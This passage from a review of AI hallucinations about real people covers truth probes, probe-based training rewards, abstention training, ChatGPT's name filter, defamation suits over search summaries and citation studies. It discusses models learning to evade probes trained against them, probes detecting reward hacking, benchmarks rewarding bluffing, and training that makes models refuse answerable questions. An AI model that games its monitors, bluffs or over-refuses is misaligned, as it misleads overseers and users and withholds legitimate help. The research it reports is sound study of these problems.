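A perfect score in this field is suspect because a benchmark's true and false answers can differ in style or length, and a probe may learn that difference instead of anything about truth. *PARALLAX* (2026) controlled for such artefacts and found that five existing methods based on internal activity were close to guessing. Only two independent methods were consistently better. The stronger, DRIFT, scored 0.729 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where word probability was almost useless at 0.54. *PARALLAX* also warns that a probe trained on text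 supplied to a model can give reversed results on text the model writes itself.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that a probe's high score cannot by itself show that activations add anything to the information in the output. To test this, researchers need to combine several output signals, such as word probabilities and agreement between answers, and then measure how much better they can predict errors when they add the activations.

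These studies cast doubt on the strongest form of the recall argument, since some probes detect errors unrelated to how familiar a person is. But they don't show that a probe can reliably catch false statements built on true associations, for which the best figure from Cheang and colleagues is 0.69. A better test would sort the errors in long biographies into associated and unassociated ones and report how many of each a probe catches.

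### Probes as training rewards

A probe can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Looking up every claim on the web is too slow and expensive for this, so in February 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, used probes to score the responses.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label examples of Gemma 3 12B's writing, and trained four probes to reproduce those labels. The first probe finds passages that make a checkable claim, and the second estimates whether the claim is false. If it seems false, the system prompts Gemma separately to keep, retract or correct it. The third probe grades retractions and the fourth grades corrections.

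During training, the reward was the relevant probe's grade multiplied by two ratings of the response from the original model, one for readability and one for staying on topic. During testing, the system could also generate 32 responses to each flagged claim, choose the most common action, and keep the response with the highest probe grade.

On 999 test prompts, some of them about people's lives, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. The reduction has three parts.

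| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The changed model | 10 | After training, the model makes fewer false claims even without the probes |
| Corrections placed in the text | 35 | The model makes fewer errors in the text that follows a correction or retraction |
| The corrections themselves | 13 | The system fixes or retracts claims that it has flagged |

*Breakdown of the 58% reduction, from Prasad and colleagues.*

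For every 100 false claims the original model made, the full system would make 42, and the trained model without the probes and corrections would make 90.

The largest part of the reduction comes from interrupting an answer before one error can lead to another. In the snowballing experiments, too, replacing an early mistake reduced the number of later ones. This effect also depends less on the training than one might infer from the 58% figure. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, reports a 24.9% reduction for the untrained model when the system asked it to reconsider flagged claims and put its replies in the text. The trained system achieved 31% without placing corrections in the text.

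In testing, the probes caught 56% of the model's false claims, and 85% of their warnings were right. Of the errors they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Of all its errors in testing, it corrected or retracted about 32%.

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer without corrections, against 63.6 for the original, so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, apart from a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a systematic mistake in its judgements could have affected the training and the results in the same way. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

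The first two probes look for checkable claims, so they could be better at catching relational errors than a search for invented names. The results do not show whether they are, because the 58% figure covers every kind of false claim.

Using the probes to choose the best of Gemma's 256 proposed corrections worked nearly 15 percentage points better than using the grades from 1 to 10 that Gemma gave them in words. The activations contained useful information that the model did not express when asked. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons models fail to use such information when they write. A model may not treat the task as factual recall, since people also ask it for fiction. Its training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that produce the words.

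### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

A model rewarded according to a probe may learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more accurate. The blog post *goodfire and training on interpretability* describes a long-standing warning in AI safety that a tool for reading a model's activity eventually stops working if developers train against it.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes never read the activations of the model in training, so that model could raise its reward only by changing its text. After training, the probes worked about equally well on the trained model's activations and on those of the frozen copy. The researchers caution that longer training might teach the model to write text that the probes misclassify.

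*Drop the Act* (2026) later reported a similar result for models that keep writing out reasoning after they have settled on an answer. On coding tasks, a frozen probe still separated this behaviour perfectly from real reasoning after the training. The result is encouraging, but a perfect score suggests that this behaviour is much easier to detect than a false claim about somebody's past.

Goodfire researchers Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agreed in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that this type of training is immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

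### Later systems

Researchers have continued to use internal signals as rewards. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) takes the reward from a model's attention, in systems that look up documents before they answer. Goodfire has since studied a different fault. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score on a task.

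There is less evidence that products people use rely on probes to check facts. Obeso and colleagues judged their own probes too unreliable for deployment. Goodfire's *Large Language Models*, a page for customers, advertises the 58% reduction but does not show that a commercial chatbot uses the method to check statements about people.

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* presents HaluGate, a narrower detector built for commercial systems. It flags the parts of an answer that aren't supported by the information supplied to the model, such as data from a search tool. If the model were given a court report and swapped the reporter and the defendant, HaluGate would at least have the correct version to compare with the answer, whereas a probe has only what the model has stored.

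## Training models to say they do not know

A probe can flag a false detail only after the detail appears in the text. Developers can also train a model to abstain, which means declining to answer or leaving out a detail when the model lacks the information. Each model has stored different facts, so the training examples have to fit the particular model.

### Learning from failed questions

For *R-Tuning* (2023), an early version of this training, Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked a model each question in a training set once. In the training text, they followed the correct answer with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. They then fine-tuned the model on both groups. Afterwards, the model answered each new question and completed a sentence about whether it was sure, which gave the researchers a confidence score for each answer.

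The gains, measured by average precision, were uneven. Average precision is high when a model's most confident answers are the correct ones. In one test on unfamiliar subject areas, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3% with this method and 64.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B did better with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 78.1% compared with 74.6% with this method.

A single answer is a rough test of what a model has stored, because the model may guess correctly or fail to recall a fact it has. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question unknown only if all of them were wrong. This avoids labelling a question unknown when the model recalls the answer only occasionally, but it also makes a lucky guess more likely. A model that picked birthdays at random would have about a 50% chance of giving the right date at least once in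 256 attempts, since $1-(364/365)^{256}\approx 0.50$.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams, and argue that this scoring helps explain why chatbots still invent answers after fine-tuning. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented information.

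Benchmark scores influence which data, training methods and models a company chooses. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four models answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

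| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

*SimpleQA results, from Kalai and colleagues. The shares of wrong answers are the difference between two published scores, one of which subtracts a point for each error.*

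The safeguard removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors, yet a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the safer version lower. The experiment demonstrates the incentive to guess, but not how much of a chatbot's guessing it causes. To measure that, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues suggest subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. They choose a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

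$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer if its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at 75% it breaks even. The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds, but the 2026 article corrects it to 3. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, and a threshold of 90% raises the penalty to 9 points.

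The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the SimpleQA experiment, the models abstained more often when the question stated a higher threshold, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues report that, without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right.

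Stating the penalty for a wrong answer makes a test fairer, but people who ask a chatbot about their neighbour don't specify how confident it should be before it answers. Developers therefore have to choose that threshold for them, and can build it into the training.

### Rewarding abstention during training

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to say they do not know. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the model generated a group of responses, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. If the reward had been +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, the model would have learned nothing from a group with one wrong answer and one "I don't know", because both would have scored −1.

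With the three-way reward, suppose a group of $G$ responses contains $C$ correct answers and $W$ wrong ones. The average reward is $(C-W)/G$, so an "I don't know" beats the average by

$$0-\frac{C-W}{G}=\frac{W-C}{G}.$$

Training therefore favours abstention when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
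|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

*Averages over four sets of short questions, without supporting documents, from Wei and colleagues. The last two columns follow from the first two.*

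The three-way reward removed more than half of the model's wrong answers and lowered its share of correct answers by only about one percentage point. Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels, the researchers' version of R-Tuning, made the model abstain nearly as often, but often on the wrong questions. When it did answer, it was right about as often as before, so the refusals had removed correct and wrong answers in roughly equal proportion. The same fine-tuning worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27% to 46%, but Qwen also lost more than half of its correct answers.

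Other researchers have adjusted the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user chooses a threshold $t$ and an abstention earns $2t-1$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns $-1$, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p-1$ on average, so answering again earns more than abstaining only when $p$ exceeds $t$. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

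A fixed reward can also make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups of responses containing only wrong answers and abstentions have the most influence on what a model learns about abstaining. In such a group, abstaining always earns the highest reward, so the model may stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer. The paper proposes a reward that accounts for what the model knows as training proceeds.

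### More correct answers and more false ones

Training with Wei's right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's share of correct answers from 32.1% to 36.7% and its share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%. Both could rise because the model stopped abstaining, and more of its new answers were wrong than right. A company that published only the accuracy figure would report an improvement despite the increase in wrong answers.

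OpenAI's PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, measures false answers separately. In 2025, OpenAI published rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, according to Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026). OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together, and o4-mini is smaller. A smaller model can store fewer facts about people, so o4-mini's higher rate doesn't point to a decline over time, although the article presents the figures as an increase with each new model.

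Anand, who compiled figures from OpenAI's model cards, lists an accuracy of 36% for o4-mini, and an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4.5, released two months earlier. If these are shares of all the questions, GPT-4.5 answered almost everything and was usually right, while o4-mini declined more often and still gave more false answers. A model's rate of false answers therefore depends on what it has stored as well as on how often it declines to answer.

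When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published error rates for long answers, including the biographies from FActScore. Without web browsing, the error rates on biographies ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models. All seven made more errors on biographies than on long answers about concepts or about objects. With browsing, five of the models had error rates of 1.0% to 5.7% on biographies. The best results are far better than ChatGPT's in 2023, when Wikipedia supported 58% of its claims, although the grading may differ. But OpenAI's charts don't show how much each model left out, and a short, vague biography can have a low error rate.

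Some newer tests count abstentions separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a test of 41 subject areas in which the model cannot search the web. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, so the pattern in Wei's small model also appears in a much stronger one.

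A single net score can hide this trade-off. A model could reach 0.57 by answering 57% of questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering all of them and getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. The first model would be much safer for questions about whether somebody has a criminal record. The test also covers many subjects besides people, so its score can't replace a current PersonQA score.

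Models that know more still sometimes answer with unjustified confidence. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently despite some sign of its own uncertainty.

### How much it helps with well-known people

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows sometimes. Suppose a model writes eight answers about a famous footballer and credits him with the same invented title in all of them. Every answer earns −1, so none is above the group's average and the model learns nothing from the question. If one of the eight had been "I don't know", training would have made that response more likely. Brzezinka's Bielik models hardly ever refused, so training would almost never have a refusal to reinforce.

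A model could still learn to abstain on other questions and carry the habit over to famous people. Cheang and colleagues achieved refusal rates of 82% for errors unconnected with the person's name and 33% for errors that drew on a real association. If these rates held for the mix of errors they found at different levels of popularity, the training would prevent roughly 81% of errors about the least popular subjects and 68% of errors about the most popular.

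This rough estimate suggests that abstention training is useful for well-known people, though less so than for obscure ones. It probably overstates the benefit for biographies, because it comes from short questions, leaves out the correct answers that training would remove, and counts every error as fixable by refusal, even though refusing to write a biography also discards its true details.

### Leaving out a single claim

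Applying a threshold to the whole answer can be too strict for a biography. A 75% threshold would block the ten-detail answer in the earlier example because it has only about a 60% chance of containing no errors, even though each detail would easily pass on its own.

In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count a biography with any falsehood as an error, but they add that it would be natural to consider how many falsehoods it contains. They also mention milder ways to express uncertainty, such as hedging, omitting details or asking the user a question. A model can also give a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for Kalai's birthday, which would have been correct.

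The threshold rule can apply to each claim separately. Suppose a model could give an accurate confidence for each claim about Ada Fjordwick, the made-up journalist.

| Claim | Confidence | Average score with a penalty of 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a journalist | 97% | +0.88 | Keep |
| She is from Bergen | 92% | +0.68 | Keep |
| She studied at the University of Oslo | 35% | −1.60 | Omit |
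| She has written crime novels | 55% | −0.80 | Omit |
| A court convicted her of fraud | 80% | +0.20 | Keep |

*Invented confidences, to illustrate a 75% threshold for each claim.*

The rule removes two of the errors but keeps the most harmful one. Accusing someone of a crime needs a much higher threshold than saying where they studied. With a threshold of 99%, an error loses 99 points, and stating the conviction would lose 19 points on average. Kalai and colleagues note that an ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. A developer could still set a stricter threshold for a few kinds of claim, such as those about crimes and illnesses.

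Claims also depend on one another. If the model omits Fjordwick's conviction, it should also omit her prison sentence. But omitting a detail can mislead readers. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, had a connection to a bribery scandal. A model with high confidence in the connection but low confidence in his role might mention only the scandal, and readers could easily take him for a suspect. The model should omit both details or look up his role.

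A model could state its confidence in a doubtful claim instead of omitting it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence with each answer. The reward combined correctness with a Brier score penalty of $(q-c)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a stated confidence of 80% therefore loses 0.04 points if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The average penalty is smallest when $q$ equals the true chance of being right, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward. The training improved both accuracy and calibration.

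Numbers like these would help readers judge whether a birth date is right, but they are a poor remedy for a false accusation. Readers who see "20% likely" beside a claim that a man murdered his sons may remember the murder and forget the number. A biography with a percentage after every detail would also be tiresome to read.

To omit or hedge the right claims, a model must judge each claim well, which is hardest when a false detail is based on a real association. The closest test of this idea is Goodfire's probe-based system, which retracted or corrected about a third of its model's errors.

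### Refusing too much

On hard questions, even a well-designed reward can make a model decline many questions it would have answered correctly. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the three-way reward of Wei and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 76.7% to 5.3%. But the model's correct answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%, and it declined 91% of the questions. Most people would accept that tradeoff if the questions were about crimes, but they might not if they were using a chatbot to research local history, where an uncertain lead can be useful.

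OpenAI has also used a much cruder method, which is to block ChatGPT from writing certain names. At the start of December 2024, users noticed that it could not write "David Mayer". *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the chatbot replied that it was unable to produce a response and ended the conversation. Willison (2024) listed other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He noted that many of them had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood had settled with OpenAI out of court.

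Willison added that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for developers, so the company had probably put a filter in its consumer apps rather than retrained the model. 404 Media's *not just david mayer chatgpt breaks when asked about two law professors* reported that one of the names anywhere in a prompt set off the error. A request to read "reyam divad" from right to left also set it off, even though that prompt doesn't contain the name in its normal order, which suggests that the filter also checked ChatGPT's replies.

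A filter of this kind matches a string of letters, so it affects everyone who shares the name. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a repost of a news article, gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Somebody could also put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page. OpenAI soon fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but several other names still produced the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. While Hood's name was blocked, ChatGPT could not repeat the false story that he had gone to prison for bribery, but nor could it tell anyone that he had exposed the scandal.

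## Keeping track of sources in conversations and retrieved pages

A chatbot that searches the web doesn't need to have stored Brian Hood's role in the bribery scandal, because the search can add a news report naming him as the whistleblower to the model's input, alongside the user's question. Researchers can then compare the model's answer with the text in its input. They can rarely make such a comparison for details the model learned in training.

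### Who wrote the word?

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test that psychologists use on people. They either gave a model a pair of words and told it to copy the second, or gave it only the first word and told it to make up a partner. The words came from the lists that produce false memories in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott method. The model then had to judge whether the second word came from the user or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers tested six open-weight models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and a version of Llama 4.

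In the first experiment, the models judged each pair straight away, either in the same reply or a few messages later. All six identified every word they had made up. The task was easy because the word was still a few lines up in the input. A model that always answered that it had made up the word would also have scored 100%, and most of the models tended towards that answer.

The models did less well on the words the user had supplied, partly because they sometimes miscopied them. Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63.2% of these words when it did everything in one reply, but it always named the right source for those it copied correctly. It miscopied only 10.4% when the task was spread over several messages, but it named the right source for 47.9% of all the supplied words.

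In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, attributing the other 62% or so to the user. The people in Garrison and colleagues' experiment also mistook their own words for outside ones more often than the reverse.

Much of the drop from 100% to 38% occurred because the models changed which answer they favoured. Suppose a model ignores the words and answers "the user" with probability $b$. It will be right about a share $b$ of the supplied words and $1-b$ of its own, so its two scores will add up to 100%. The models' actual scores, 76.34% and 38.46%, add up to 114.8%, so on average they did only a little better than a model that ignored the words.

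In other conversations, the same six models were told at the start of each new message whether their last answer was right. Their scores were almost equal, at 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for their own. The sum, 113.2%, was slightly lower than before. This feedback removed the average bias towards "the user" but did not make the models better, on average, at telling the sources apart.

The average hides large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues measured how well each model distinguished the sources by

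$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of its own words that a model correctly claims, $F$ is the share of supplied words that it wrongly claims, and $z$ converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution. A score of 0 means no discrimination, and a score of 2 corresponds to about 84% accuracy for a model with no bias. Without feedback, most models scored near 0, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. With feedback, it improved to 2.28 after 10 pairs, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95. A negative score means that Gemma could tell the sources apart to some extent but tended to give the wrong label.

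However, feedback also made the odds of miscopying a supplied word 3.7 times as high. Within a conversation, the models' average confidence was only 0.001 points higher for correct judgements than for wrong ones, so it could not be used to tell which judgements were correct.

The models may not always have had the words in their input. The researchers kept the pairs and the later questions in one conversation but left the maximum input length at their software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs may have dropped out. This is less likely to explain the poor results after only 10 pairs.

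### Why a biography is a different test

In the word-pair task, every word has a visible author because a chat system marks which messages come from the user and which from the model. When a model writes a biography from memory, no similar record shows where each detail came from. If the biography contains a true birthplace and an invented prison sentence, the model would be right to say it wrote both. It would be more useful to check whether a document supports each detail, which the word-pair task doesn't test.

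The instructions also required the models to make up a word, so nothing they made up was false. Ranjan and colleagues say they did not test factual content or retrieved documents. They also observed only what the models wrote, so their results don't show which internal process failed.

The experiment is more relevant to a long conversation about somebody. Suppose a model invents a fraud conviction for Ada Fjordwick, the made-up journalist, in its first reply. Ten messages later, it might treat the conviction as evidence from the user and generate more false details based on it. Researchers could test this by giving a model a short profile of an invented person, asking it to fill in missing details, and later asking which details the original profile contained.

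### Lawsuits over search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with search results and link to web pages. A summary can include a false statement because the search returned a page about someone with a similar name, because the model mixed up who did what on a page about the right person, or because it added a detail that isn't on any of the pages. People who sue over a summary usually see only the text and its links, so they can't tell which of these happened.

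James Keene's suit against Google illustrates the difficulty. Keene was in prison for drug dealing when he befriended another prisoner, Larry Hall, to get him to confess to murder, a story dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. Hall was serving a life sentence for kidnapping, so any page that tells Keene's story is likely to mention Hall's sentence too.

Keene alleges that Google described him in May 2025 as serving life without parole, citing Wikipedia, and later as serving life for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny, he denies that the Wikipedia article contained the claim. He also alleges that in June 2026, an Overview placed him in prison in Butner, North Carolina.

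The life sentence could well be Hall's. If prison records also place Hall in Butner, that would be strong evidence that the summary attached Hall's sentence to another man's name, much as Copilot did with the court reporter Martin Bernklau. The Wikipedia article could then have been correct. But Hall was convicted of kidnapping, which doesn't explain the three murders. Those might have come from the suspicions about him or from the model's guesswork.

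The summaries that Keene cites changed over time. He alleges that in late September 2026, an Overview listed him as sentenced to ten years for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. He says he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons crime. If he is right, the Overview no longer mentioned the murders but still contained a false detail, which readers would be less likely to question because the rest of the account was plausible.

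Keene says Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error in its AI platform. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed, but no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

A different kind of confusion may have affected Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada. CKOM reports that he is suing Google over a summary that he says falsely listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm. The Sipekne'katik First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary in December 2025 and cancelled his concert. It later apologised, explaining that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you" (Stoddard, 2026, *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*).

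Gadget Review attributes the error to a convicted man with the same surname. The apology is consistent with this but doesn't mention another man, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Google's response doesn't confirm it or rule it out. Search Engine Journal quotes a spokesperson who said in general terms that the company improves its systems using cases where Overviews misinterpret web content. The false summary no longer appears.

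A case about companies provides firmer evidence of mistaken identity. A Munich court found that an Overview had wrongly linked two German publishers to dubious business practices. The summary drew on a warning about another company, according to the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2026).

A dispute in Minnesota may involve a similar mistake. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reports that after the state's attorney general took action against several solar companies, another solar company alleged that Google's AI Overviews had falsely named it as a defendant. Four of the company's officers, whom some of the Overviews named, joined its suit against Google. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports their allegation that none of the pages Google linked to supported the claims. If so, the links made a false claim look supported.

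### How often AI search gets the source wrong

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in the Columbia Journalism Review. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%.

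Few of the wrong answers expressed any doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its replies, and it never declined to answer. Grok 3 cited 154 web addresses that led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model with a right-or-wrong reward.

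The researchers ran each query only once, and some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. A tool that can't read an article may have no way to identify it, but it can still decline to answer. The test is also weak evidence of how accurately the tools describe people, since few users paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from.

A larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC used real questions from audiences. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common significant problems were with sourcing (31% of answers) and accuracy (20%).

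| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 4% or less |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 4% or less |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% or less |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 54% |

*Share of answers with each problem in May and June 2025, from the EBU. The last column covers phrases such as "according to" a named broadcaster that the links did not bear out.*

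Some of the errors were about people. ChatGPT attributed a quotation from Yulia Svyrydenko, then a Ukrainian minister, to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right speaker. Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin without citing a source, though it cited sources for other claims in the same answer. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

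When asked who the pope was in May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) notes that the page ChatGPT cited had the correct answer. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. Years of training text about Pope Francis may have outweighed a newer page. If so, giving a model the right document doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

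The figures describe products from mid-2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and later versions may do better. In the BBC's data, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing about six months apart. The rounds used different questions and, for some assistants, different product versions, so the comparison is approximate. The EBU hoped to repeat the research regularly, but the 2025 study appears to be its latest.

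### Does searching reduce false claims about people?

The best evidence that search helps comes from OpenAI's tests of long answers, in which error rates on biographies were generally much lower with web browsing. Hu and colleagues also found that giving models the profiles of two similar scientists almost eliminated mistakes in choosing between them. But both results concern people with substantial public records, and Hu's models didn't have to find the right profiles themselves.

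A search for a private citizen may return nothing, or mostly pages about someone else. Suppose two men in Trondheim share a name. One has never been in the news, and the other has a fraud conviction that several newspapers covered. Someone who asks a chatbot about the first man may get an accurate account of the second, with working links. This could be worse than an invented story, because a reader who follows the links will find that the crime was real.

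Search can also make models less likely to decline a question. The EBU cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, after they had begun searching the web. NewsGuard saw this as one reason the chatbots repeated more false information about the news. In the EBU's own study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. If a search finds any pages, a model may have enough material to write an answer even when it should decline.

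Developers could reduce the risk by making the system confirm a person's identity before it uses a page. The page would have to match the person's name and another detail the user had supplied, such as occupation, home town or date of birth. If the user had given only a name, the chatbot could ask which person they meant. This check would have helped in MacIsaac's case if the system did confuse him with another man, since even their first names would presumably have differed. It would not help with Keene, because a page about him can also describe Hall's crimes.

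### Do required citations help?

The EBU's results suggest that a developer could greatly improve an assistant's citations without making its answers much more accurate. Significant sourcing problems ranged from 15% of answers for Copilot and Perplexity to 72% for Gemini, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many other ways.

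Citations do make errors easier to find, but how easy depends on the error.

| What went wrong | Example | What a reader finds at the link |
|---|---|---|
| The page is about somebody else | MacIsaac, if a namesake was the cause | Real convictions of another man |
| The answer confuses people on the page | Svyrydenko's words attributed to Zelensky | The correct speaker |
| The page doesn't support the claim | The Minnesota solar company, as it alleges | No such accusation against it |
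| The page doesn't exist | Many of Grok 3's links | An error message |

*Four kinds of citation error.*

Software can detect a dead link, and a second model can check whether a page supports a claim. A page about someone else with the same name may pass both checks, because the link works and the page supports every detail of the claim except whom it is about.

To catch a reversed role, developers could require the model to copy the exact sentence that supports each serious accusation. If the model claimed that a court convicted Ada Fjordwick of fraud, the closest match in her article would be a sentence naming Nils Havrevik as the defendant. Models sometimes alter quotations, so ordinary software would need to confirm that the sentence appears on the page, and a second check would need to compare the names. This should work better than a bare link, but it would need testing on real biographies,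 where a sentence may refer to the defendant only as "he".

Leaving these checks to readers is risky. In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In Keene's case, Google argued that its Overviews were not statements of fact, and pointed to a disclaimer that AI may make mistakes. Google was assuming that readers are cautious, but many don't seem to be.

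### Do prompts that name a source help?

Users can also ask a chatbot to rely on a particular source. Every question in the EBU study began with such a request, for example "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often named the requested broadcaster without using its pages. In one answer, it named NPR, the American public radio network, as a source, but none of the answer's 11 links led there. The EBU suspects that the request itself encouraged Gemini to name the broadcaster without using it.

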